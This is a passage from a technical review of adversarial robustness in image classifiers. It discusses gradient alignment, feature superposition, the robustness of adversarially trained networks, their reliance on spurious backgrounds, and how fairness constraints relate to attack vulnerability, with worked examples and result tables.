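classification loss + λ × Σ_c [1 − cos(∇f_c(x), g_c(x))]

where f_c is the network's score for class c and g_c(x) is a target, a direction in which image x should change to look more like class c. The cosine is 1 when the gradient and the target point the same way, whatever their lengths. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

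Good targets are hard to find. Ganz and colleagues tried four kinds. The three simple ones subtract the current image from a representative of class c, which is an arbitrary training image from the class, the average of the class's training images, or the image in the class closest to the current one. The fourth comes from a diffusion model. It is the direction that makes a noisy version of the image more probable as a member of class c, minus the direction that makes it more probable as an image of any kind.

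They began with two-dimensional points on the same line as in the two-pixel example. Both an ordinary network and one trained with nearest-neighbour targets classified every test point correctly. Under attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and to 75.5% for the one trained with nearest-neighbour targets.

On photographs, they first checked by eye that following the gradients produced features of the intended class, then measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered images, then under ℓ2 attack. For the CIFAR and STL datasets, the attacks could change each image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5.

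| Images and network | Ordinary training | Class-average targets | Diffusion targets | Adversarial training (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.6 / 0.0 | 81.4 / 47.3 | 78.6 / 55.4 | 86.8 / 60.8 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5 / 0.9 | 79.0 / 13.7 | 85.8 / 61.0 | 72.8 / 43.0 |
| STL, ResNet18 | 82.6 / 0.0 | 70.7 / 58.9 | 74.8 / 66.0 | 55.0 / 46.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 74.4 / 0.0 | 58.9 / 19.9 | 55.9 / 29.3 | 58.1 / 30.5 |
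| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet18 | 61.2 / 2.4 | 50.0 / 19.2 | 57.4 / 25.2 | not reported |

The gains over ordinary training were very large. Diffusion targets beat adversarial training on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, and on the vision transformer, where adversarial training from scratch works badly. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training was better on both measures. Adversarial training on ℓ∞ attacks also gave much better robustness to those attacks (37.6% versus 24.0%).

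Raising λ made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. Adding the new term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from 43.5% to 45.8% and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images.

### Whether the targets bring in robustness by another route

Ganz and colleagues tried to exclude two known ways of producing robustness. They did not copy gradients from a robust network, which would have made the argument circular, and they did not penalise large gradients, since cosine similarity ignores a gradient's length. But the targets they used seem to reintroduce both effects indirectly.

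Training on the diffusion targets is similar to learning from a robust network, even though nobody trained the diffusion model to resist attacks. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two directions is the gradient of log p(c | noisy image), which is the gradient an ideal classifier of noisy images would have. Such a classifier has to tolerate noise, much like the smoothed networks that Kaur and colleagues studied.

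The simpler targets involve no second network, and they still brought accuracy under ℓ2 attack to between 42% and 47% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Geometry may explain this. Both of the earlier two-pixel classifiers raise the score by 5 between the points (0, 0) and (1, 2), but the gradient that points straight from the first point to the second has length 2.24, while the other has length 5. A network whose gradient points toward the other class can therefore separate the classes with a smaller gradient, which makes the network harder to attack.

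This geometry does not depend on what people can see. Subtracting one photograph from an arbitrary photograph of another class gives an image like a double exposure, but using these images as targets led to 46.6% accuracy under attack, almost the same as using class averages. A good control would use targets that separate the classes equally well but look meaningless. Without it, the experiment shows that the direction of the gradient matters for robustness, but not that readability is the cause.

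A mathematical example also gives reason to doubt that aligned gradients guarantee robustness. Tsipras and colleagues describe data with one feature that matches the class 95% of the time and many features that are each only slightly informative. Suppose there are 10,000 of these weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average that leans 0.03 towards the correct class. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the lean, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Every feature carries information about the class, so the gradient lies along the signal, as Srinivas and colleagues require, but this does not protect the classifier from the attack.

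It is less clear whether robustness guarantees aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues write that earlier networks trained with gradient penalties were robust without having aligned gradients. Srinivas and colleagues found aligned gradients when they trained with such a penalty at moderate strengths, but not at high ones. Networks that are accurate and moderately robust usually have aligned gradients, apparently because both robustness and alignment follow from a network's insensitivity to input changes that leave the data manifold.

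*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) makes use of this connection by using adversarially trained networks to guide edits that show how an image would have to change to be classified differently. If the classifier being explained is a different network, though, the edits may look natural because of the robust network rather than the classifier. Readable gradients may also help attackers reconstruct a model's training images. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that more robust models generally give these attackers more recognisable gradients, and suggests this as one reason why robustness predicts leakage.

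### Features that share dimensions

Another explanation concerns how the network represents features internally. A feature here is a property such as "contains wheels", rather than an input pixel. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. Some of the directions must then overlap, so reading one feature also picks up part of another.

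Suppose a network has two dimensions for four features, which are evidence of a cat, a dog, a truck and a ship. It can store cat and truck as opposite directions on one axis, and dog and ship as opposite directions on the other. The cat reading is then the cat evidence minus the truck evidence. This rarely matters, because few photographs contain both. But suppose an image has cat evidence of 1 and dog evidence of 0.8, and the network correctly classifies it as a cat. If an attacker adds truck evidence of 0.3, the cat reading falls to 0.7 while the dog reading stays at 0.8, so the network classifies the image as a dog. With four dimensions, one for each feature, the same change would not have affected the cat reading.

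Superposition also makes a network hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. If it causes adversarial vulnerability as well, reducing it should help with both problems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition and vulnerability affect each other, using small artificial networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data, since a network packs in more features when each one is rare.

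The networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. But vulnerability dipped when features were stored in opposite pairs, as in the cat and truck example, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

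*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that removing superposition can remove vulnerability. In its artificial task, a network had to name the class with the most evidence. When the network had fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded and closely matched the pattern predicted from the overlaps between features (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When it had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any perturbation size tried, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered which class had the most evidence.

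The evidence from realistic networks is much weaker. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in ResNet18, so they could test only whether adversarial training reduces it. They couldn't measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few features at a time. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

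Alternatively, robust networks may discard fine detail and so have fewer features to represent, however much those features overlap. Autoencoder scores also warrant some caution. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Stevinson and colleagues adjusted the overlap between classes in vision transformers by narrowing the layer just before the output. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Yet ordinary vision transformers have almost no resistance to attack (the 0.9% in Ganz and colleagues' results), so overlap between the output classes can't be the main cause there. Overlap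 might still arise in earlier layers, which are harder to examine. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

Superposition lets a network represent more features than it otherwise could, because the features share dimensions. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect that a network without superposition would lose capacity. If superposition turns out to be a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, making networks robust will mean giving up some of that capacity.

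### The set of images that a network accepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network would confidently call a cat, including those that no person would. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9.

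They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupied. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2² / 2 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100 / 82 = 1.2, because one direction dominates.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a set of images can spread in up to 3,072 directions. A ratio that measures how many of these directions a set spreads in was about 10 for real photographs of one class and about 3,060 for the images an ordinary network accepted. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which spreads in nearly every direction must come close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the average squared distance from a random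 image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set goes from spreading in a few dimensions to spreading in all of them.

Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower ratios, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250, far above that of real photographs. Samples from most classes looked like noise, even in some fairly robust networks. No samples were recognisable in a network with 43% accuracy under attack. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and these classes had ratios of only 80 to 140. Robustness therefore does not make all of a network's gradients lead to meaningful pictures, at least when the search starts from noise.

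The correlation between dimension and robustness results partly from the method. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs only a few small steps to reach a probability of 0.9, so the samples remain almost identical to the initial random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise more, which gives the gradient more chance to produce a common pattern across samples. The 0.9 threshold is also far more extreme for robust networks, because they give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%.

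The claim that robustness requires a low-dimensional set is also too strong. In the two-pixel example, the images that score above a given threshold fill half the plane for both classifiers, yet one classifier is more than twice as hard to attack. If a network's output did not change when an image moved off the manifold, it would still classify a cat as a cat after any amount of off-manifold noise, so the set of images it classifies as cats would extend in all those directions. This makes the explanation from Srinivas and colleagues hard to reconcile with the one from Salvatore and colleagues. Both explanations may hold for real networks because the first study measured responses near photographs and the second started far from them.

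### Readable, accurate and useful

In most of this work, "interpretable" has meant "looks meaningful to people", which is different from fidelity. The gradients (5, 0) and (1, 2) in the two-pixel example are equally accurate because each correctly gives its classifier's response to a small change in each pixel, but only one looks like a real image.

An explanation that looks meaningful isn't necessarily useful either. A stricter test is whether people can use it to predict what the model will do. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large collections of images and serve many purposes.

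The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each model. They showed participants where each feature responded in nine images, along with a synthetic image that strongly activated it. In one task, participants saw a new image and clicked where they thought the feature would respond. In the other, they described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

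| Model | Clicking score (chance = 50) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than the supervised model of the same size. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on any of three visual tasks, and conclude that interpretability is independent of capability. With only six models, this is weak evidence. For image classification and dividing images into regions, all the correlations were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a trade-off remains possible.

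The best predictor of the clicking score was how concentrated a feature's response was on one part of the image, with a correlation of 0.91. Concentration was measured by the same Hoyer index that Lunk and colleagues applied to gradients. People also did better with models that group objects into broad categories as humans do, but not with models that match human judgements of fine visual detail. The study included no adversarially trained network. Such networks might score well, since adversarial training can make gradients more concentrated, but a gradient map is not the same as the response of an internal feature.

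People's confidence was a poor indicator of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though their clicking score was lowest for those features and they agreed least about what the features were.

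## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

The background of a photograph is often a good clue to its subject, because most photographed otters are in water and most cars are on roads. But the background is a spurious feature, because it doesn't determine the label. An animal's shape does, which makes it a core feature. Several researchers had argued that models are vulnerable to attack because they rely on spurious features, which suggests that adversarial training should reduce this reliance. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that adversarial training often increases it.

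### Why robust training can favour a spurious feature

Suppose a classifier has one core feature and one spurious feature, and both equal the label (+1 or −1) on every training example. With weights (1, 0), it uses only the core feature, while with weights (0.5, 0.5), it relies equally on both. Either way, each training example's score equals its label, so the two classifiers predict equally well on the training data.

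An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.4 makes the two classifiers unequal. The attack lowers the margin (the score in the correct direction) by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 for the first classifier and 0.4 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.28 for the second. The drop is smaller for the second because the attacker has to divide a perturbation of fixed length between two features. Adversarial training therefore spreads weight onto the spurious feature.

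An ℓ∞ attacker can move both features by 0.4 at once, which shifts each classifier's score by 0.40, so the attack does not favor using the spurious feature. It does if the spurious feature is three times larger (+3 or −3), because a weight of 1/3 on this feature alone then gives the same scores, and either attack shifts them by only 0.13.

| Spurious feature | Weights (core, spurious) | Margin lost, ℓ2 | Margin lost, ℓ∞ | Margin when the spurious feature is reversed |
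|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| ±1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
| ±3 | (0, 1/3) | 0.13 | 0.13 | −1 |

The last column is for an unattacked example whose spurious feature points to the wrong class, such as an otter on a lawn. The second classifier gives no clear prediction, and the third misclassifies it.

If the spurious feature is smaller than the core feature, ℓ∞ training ignores it but ℓ2 training does not. The same was true of the weaker pixel in the earlier example of sparse gradients.

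### The general formula

In this example, ordinary training might also produce (0.5, 0.5), so it doesn't prove that adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this problem with a linear regression model in which the label is a weighted sum of the core features plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones but add no further information, so ordinary training puts no weight on them given enough data.

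The loss under attack follows in three steps:

1. The worst permitted change increases the size of each prediction error by ε‖θ‖*, where θ stands for the weights and ‖·‖* is the dual norm of the attacker's norm.
2. Squaring and averaging gives the ordinary mean squared error σ², plus 2ε‖θ‖* times the average size of an error, plus ε²‖θ‖*².
3. The features and the noise follow bell curves, so the errors do too, and their average size is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.80σ.

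With c₁ = √(2/π), the result is

loss under attack = (1 − c₁²) × σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖*)²

When ε is 0, only σ² remains, and the best weights are zero on every spurious feature. When ε is larger, weights that give a somewhat larger σ can be better if their norm is smaller.

For example, suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The label is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With ε = 0.4, the formula gives:

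| Weights (core, spurious) | Ordinary loss | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.202 | 0.295 |

Using the spurious feature nearly triples the ordinary loss, but it lowers the loss under ℓ2 attack. Under ℓ∞ attack it has no benefit.

Moayeri and colleagues minimised this loss for a model with two core and three spurious features. As the budget grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training put more of the weight on the spurious features. ℓ∞ training did so only after the researchers scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, models that could use both lost more accuracy than models restricted to core features.

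The theory assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs. This is reasonable for an object and its background, but not for an object's shape and colour, which occupy the same pixels.

### Evidence from 20 robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on photographs by comparing 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same designs on five benchmarks. Other researchers had trained the 20 networks, using ResNet18 and ResNet50. Each design had one network for each of five ℓ2 budgets (0.25 to 5) and five ℓ∞ budgets (0.5/255 to 8/255).

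*ImageNet-9* has nine broad classes and contains images of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it is random. The background gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on the two versions.

*Waterbirds*, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), consists of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. The gap here is the difference in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

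*RIVAL10* and *Salient ImageNet-1M* mark which parts of an image contain the object or other core features. The researchers added noise either to these parts or to the rest of the image and compared how much accuracy fell in each case.

| Test | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9: larger background gap than the ordinary network | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds: larger gap than the ordinary network | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
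| RIVAL10: relative sensitivity to the object | Falls as the budget grows | Falls as the budget grows |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative sensitivity to core features | Falls as the budget grows | No such fall |

The ℓ2 results agree closely with the theory. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds lowered the accuracy of the ResNet50 with the largest ℓ2 budget by a relative 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50. The ℓ∞ results are mixed, as expected if the effect depends on the size of the spurious features. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that backgrounds count as "smaller" in Salient ImageNet-1M because, with 1,000 classes, a slight change to a background may make it typical of another class, whereas RIVAL10 has only ten classes with very different backgrounds. They did not measure the size of the background features, so this is a conjecture.

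For the Waterbirds test, the researchers took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer on the bird images. The larger gaps therefore show that robust features made the background relatively easy for that layer to use, but not what a network would learn from adversarial training on Waterbirds itself.

Lower accuracy could instead explain all these results. The ResNet50 with the 18.9% drop was 56.1% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 75.8% for the normally trained network. A network that is worse at recognising objects, for whatever reason, might depend more on backgrounds. Normally trained networks with equally low accuracy would have been a useful control.

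Moayeri and colleagues partly addressed this by testing networks on two sets of images harder than ImageNet. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to both objects and backgrounds, but objects still appear against their usual backgrounds. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects at home, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. If robust networks were less accurate overall, both sets should affect them in the same way. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary ImageNet accuracy across networks, but on ObjectNet the fraction was lower for the robust ones.

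The contrast supports their explanation, but ObjectNet does not isolate the effect of backgrounds. Robust networks could also be worse at recognising a chair from an odd angle. It may also be wrong to expect networks to lose a constant fraction of their accuracy, since a less accurate ordinary network might also lose a larger share on a harder test.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, provide a better comparison because they tested 89 models and could see the general trend. For 357 ImageNet classes, they compared accuracy on the images with the strongest and the weakest spurious cues. Every model did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30 points. Adversarially trained models did worse without them than other models' results would predict, while CLIP, which learned from a much larger collection of images and captions, did better. (The paper's introduction gives the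 opposite order, but the detailed results and the earlier work it cites agree with the order given here.)

The researchers used an adversarially trained network to find the cues, so this comparison may overrepresent the cues that such networks rely on. The variance between classes was also 3.1 times the variance between models, so for a typical class, the training images probably matter more than whether the training was adversarial.

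### A tint that an attacker cannot remove

The theory also implies that a spurious feature can make a model more robust. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most CIFAR-10 images red in five classes and green in the other five, and gave the rest the opposite tint. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked them on test images with the same mixture of tints. Networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate, and their advantage was up to four times larger under attack than on unattacked images.

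This happens because the tint is a large change. It adds 0.25 to one colour channel in each of 1,024 pixels, which gives it an ℓ2 length of up to 0.25 × √1,024 = 8. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, as in Ganz and colleagues' tests, can barely alter it, so the tint remains a usable cue even though it has nothing to do with the object. Real backgrounds also cover many pixels, so models may rely on them for the same reason. But real backgrounds vary far more than a uniform tint, so the experiment shows only that the effect is possible.

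The result limits the older claim that adversarial vulnerability comes from spurious features. Adversarial training should discourage a model from using the spurious features that are easy to attack, but other spurious features are harder to attack than the object itself.

It also fits with the experiment on two-block images, where robust networks' gradients left out the meaningless block. That block was irrelevant but not spurious in the sense used here, because it appeared equally often with both classes. Relying on such a feature does not help a network classify the images, even if the feature is hard to attack.

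### When ℓ∞ attacks reduce spurious reliance

Moayeri and colleagues noticed that ℓ∞ training sometimes seemed to reduce a wider ResNet50's reliance on backgrounds, which their theory could not explain. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) identified conditions under which this can happen in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They varied how often the spurious feature matches the label and how easily each feature separates the classes. For a single feature, separability is the squared distance from a class's average to the midpoint between the classes, divided by the variance within a class.

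Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the model and the attack keep changing together. They therefore replaced it with a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on unaltered data.
2. Shift every training example by a small amount in the direction that most harms this classifier.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted examples.
4. Compare both classifiers on unaltered test data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

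With moderate bias, where the spurious feature is often but not almost always right, ℓ∞ shifts improved the second classifier over a broad range of separabilities. With severe bias, they helped only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one, and when the spurious feature was easier, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ shifts could make the classifier worse. ℓ2 shifts brought no consistent improvement in any setting.

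The formula for the second classifier's weights suggests a reason. If both features have a variance of 1, an ℓ∞ shift of ε makes the weights proportional to

(μ₁ − ε, cμ₂ − ε)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distances of the class averages from the midpoint for the core and spurious features. The number c is larger when the spurious feature matches the label more often. The same amount comes off both weights, so the smaller one loses a larger share of its value. If the weights were (2, 1), subtracting 0.1 gives (1.9, 0.9), and the spurious feature's share of the total falls from 33% to 32%. If they were (1, 2), its share rises from 67% to 68%. An ℓ2 shift takes more from the larger weight, in proportion to its size, so it does not have this effect. The rule is only approximate because c changes slightly as well.

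So ℓ∞ training tends to increase reliance on whichever feature the ordinary classifier already relied on more. When bias is moderate or the core feature is easily separated, that is usually the core feature. The same tendency towards a few large weights also makes the gradients of ℓ∞-trained networks sparse.

Wang, Pan and Wang tested these conditions only on artificial data with two features, not on photographs, because separability is difficult to measure in real data. Their results with linear classifiers confirmed the calculations, and standard adversarial training gave a similar pattern. The budget was 0.01, or a hundredth of a feature's standard deviation in the calculations, so the conditions might differ for the much stronger attacks that people use in practice.

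It is also unclear whether the effect depends on a feature's separability or its size. In the published calculations, every feature has the same variance, so a feature that is easier to separate is also larger relative to the attack budget. Moayeri and colleagues' argument is about size. Multiplying a feature by three makes it harder to attack but no easier to separate, so an experiment that varied the two independently could show which drives the effect.

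### Accurate maps of a model that uses the background

None of these experiments on backgrounds tested whether robust training made explanations more or less accurate, so their implications for saliency maps have to be inferred, though the two-feature example makes the inference fairly safe. The classifier with weights (0, 1/3) has the same gradient for every input, so its explanation is perfectly stable. The explanation is also as sparse as possible, since only one entry is nonzero, and it correctly shows which feature the classifier uses, but that feature is spurious. Similarly, a robust network's map could be sparse, stable and accurate while highlighting the water around an otter, because the network itself wrongly relies on the water.

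A common test of saliency maps, whether they highlight the main object, could miss a network's reliance on the background. Nourelahi and colleagues found that the gradient maps of robust networks highlighted the main object better, which seems to conflict with these networks' greater reliance on backgrounds. Both could be true if a robust network's map concentrates more on the object only because it contains less noise. Researchers could easily measure the share of attribution that falls on the background in ImageNet-9 before and after adversarial training, and run a removal test on each network.

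*Spuriosity Rankings* used an adversarially trained ResNet50 to find spurious features, because its gradients are easier to read. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers selected the five internal units that contributed most to the class score. People then examined the five images in the class that activated each unit most, along with heatmaps of the responsible areas and versions of the images altered to amplify whatever the unit detects. They judged 630 of the 5,000 class-unit pairs to be spurious, including rippling water for otters and human hands for rhinoceros beetles.

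In the X-ray experiments, people struggled to notice spurious signals they did not suspect. This procedure makes such signals easier to find because it selects the images in which a cue is strongest, so nobody has to guess the cue first. A person must still recognise the cue as spurious. The study also did not compare the robust network's maps with an ordinary network's, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial training helped.

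An auditor's findings about a robust network may also apply to other models. Across pairs of the 89 models, the correlation between the two models' accuracy gaps by class averaged 0.69. The models seem to have learned many of the same shortcuts from the same images.

The researchers also reduced this reliance by retraining only the final layer of five models, one of them adversarially trained, on the 100 images per class with the weakest spurious cues. This cut the accuracy gap by 10 to 20 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. They did not report whether the adversarially trained model kept its resistance to attack. If that model had used backgrounds because they are hard to attack, retraining might have removed some of its resistance.

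### When the spurious feature is a sensitive attribute

If the spurious feature is gender or skin colour instead of a lawn, the same mechanism becomes a fairness problem. Adversarial training could lead a model to rely more on a person's group because an attacker can't easily change the features that indicate it. Published tests of closely related questions have not settled whether this happens.

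Much of the research on "fairness" in adversarial training concerns differences in accuracy between classes, which are the labels a classifier predicts. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training widens these differences, with errors rising much more on cats and dogs than on cars and ships. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* also describes the harm to fairness as larger disparities between classes. However, a classifier could be equally accurate on every class and still rely on race.

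A more relevant case is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train models to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is a spurious feature in this task because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. *Spuriosity Rankings* also found a racial cue in these images. Some of the robust network's internal units responded to faces instead of hair, and the images that activated them most showed people of similar skin colour. The researchers warn that a model may therefore fail on blond people with brown skin. This shows that robust features can carry information about race, but not that adversarial training increases a model's reliance on it.

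Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, tested a close relative of adversarial training, a penalty on the length of the input gradient. They measured accuracy on the group that each network served worst:

| Dataset (spurious feature) | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, with penalty | Overall, ordinary | Overall, with penalty |
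|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA hair colour (gender) | 49.9% | 82.7% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 58.2% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

The penalty had opposite effects on the two datasets, possibly because of the size of the features. In CelebA the core feature, hair colour, covers a large area with strong contrast, while in Waterbirds the spurious feature, the background, fills most of the picture. But the CelebA result may not mean that the network relied less on gender. A network that called more people blond, whatever their gender, would also make fewer mistakes on blond men and lose some overall accuracy. Accuracy for each of the four combinations of gender and hair colour would help show which happened.

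*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on adversarial training itself. Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to predict high income from census records. The ℓ∞ attacker could change six numerical features, such as age and working hours, but none of the categorical ones. Sex was not an input, but the dataset's categorical features include marital status and family relationship, which Begley and colleagues had found a model can use as substitutes for sex. In the two-feature example, relying on a feature that the attacker can't change carries no robustness penalty, so adversarial training should favour such substitutes.

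The table shows results on unaltered data, averaged over three runs. Both gaps are percentage-point differences between men and women, and men have the higher rate in each.

| Measure | Logistic regression, ordinary → robust | Neural network, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 18.95 → 18.48 | 18.64 → 18.30 |
| True positive rate gap | 12.21 → 17.32 | 7.99 → 8.74 |

The demographic parity gap hardly changed, which is evidence against a large shift towards substitutes for sex. The gap in true positive rates grew by about 5 points for the logistic regression, in the direction the theory predicts, but the figure varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. Rivas and Frank also cite earlier work by Sooksatra and colleagues in which adversarial training on the same census data increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds.

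Their training attack was also weak. It had a nominal budget of 0.3 standard deviations but took ten steps of 0.01, so it could not move a feature by more than 0.1. Stronger attacks would put more pressure on the model to rely on features that the attacker cannot change.

Neither gap measures reliance directly. A model could shift weight from working hours to marital status and still approve the same share of men and women. For the logistic regression, comparing the weights on marital status and relationship before and after adversarial training would show whether reliance changed. For the neural network, the comparison would require feature attributions, with a fidelity test for each version of the model.

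## Whether fairness constraints make models easier to attack

Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that fairness constraints move a model's decision boundary, the line between one decision and another, closer to the inputs the model classifies. An attacker can then reverse a decision with a smaller change to the input.

Suppose a bank approves applicants who score above 0, and an attacker can change any score by up to 0.3. An applicant who scores 0.5 is safe, because the attack can only lower the score to 0.2. If a fairness correction raises the cut-off to 0.3, the same attack gets the applicant refused. But the correction also makes some decisions safer. With the old cut-off, an attacker could get an applicant who scored −0.1 approved. With the new one, the attack can't raise that applicant's score enough. The overall effect depends on whether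 more people score within 0.3 of the new cut-off than of the old one.

### A theorem about two groups

Tran and colleagues prove their result for a classifier that compares a single number with a cut-off. It has to separate two equally large classes whose values follow bell curves. One class is compact, with mean μ₋ and a standard deviation of 1. The other is spread out, with a higher mean μ₊ and a standard deviation of K. Fairness here means equal error rates in the two classes, so the classes are also the protected groups. The fair cut-off is

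μ₋ + (μ₊ − μ₋) / (K + 1)

which is equally many standard deviations from both means. The table applies their formulas to means of −1 and 1, K = 2 and an attack budget of 0.2. "Lost to attack" is the share of a class that the classifier gets right until someone attacks it.

| Cut-off | Error, compact | Error, spread out | Lost to attack, compact | Lost to attack, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
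| Most accurate (0.24) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| Fair (−0.33) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Most robust (0.39) | 8.2% | 38.1% | 3.5% | 3.9% |

Fairness moves the cut-off down into the compact class, and robustness moves it up, away from that class. Tran and colleagues prove that the three cut-offs always come in this order, provided the budget and K are not too large. With these means and this budget, K can be at most about 3.6, so one of the paper's own illustrations, with K = 10, is outside the limits. They also prove that the fair cut-off has the smallest average distance to the data of any cut-off between the two means, and that a weaker fairness penalty moves the cut-off only part of the way there.

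The theorem concerns the average over both classes. After the correction, the attack adds more error on the compact class than it did before, but slightly less on the spread-out class, which the correction was meant to help. The spread-out class is also better protected overall, since its total error under attack, including mistakes the model makes without an attack, falls from 38.9% to 28.5%.

The theorem also covers only the case where the groups are the classes. It does not cover a loan model, for example, because each racial group includes people who repay and people who default.

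### Tests on image classifiers

Tran and colleagues tested whether fairness constraints make networks easier to attack, using UTKFace (more than 20,000 photographs of faces), CIFAR-10 and FMNIST. They added a fairness penalty to the training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. As λ rose, accuracy became more equal across groups, but the networks made more mistakes overall and became easier to attack. The share of images that attacks caused the networks to misclassify was up to 9% larger than for ordinary networks. The results were similar for several network designs, for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, and for another fairness method that concentrates on the groups with the highest losses.

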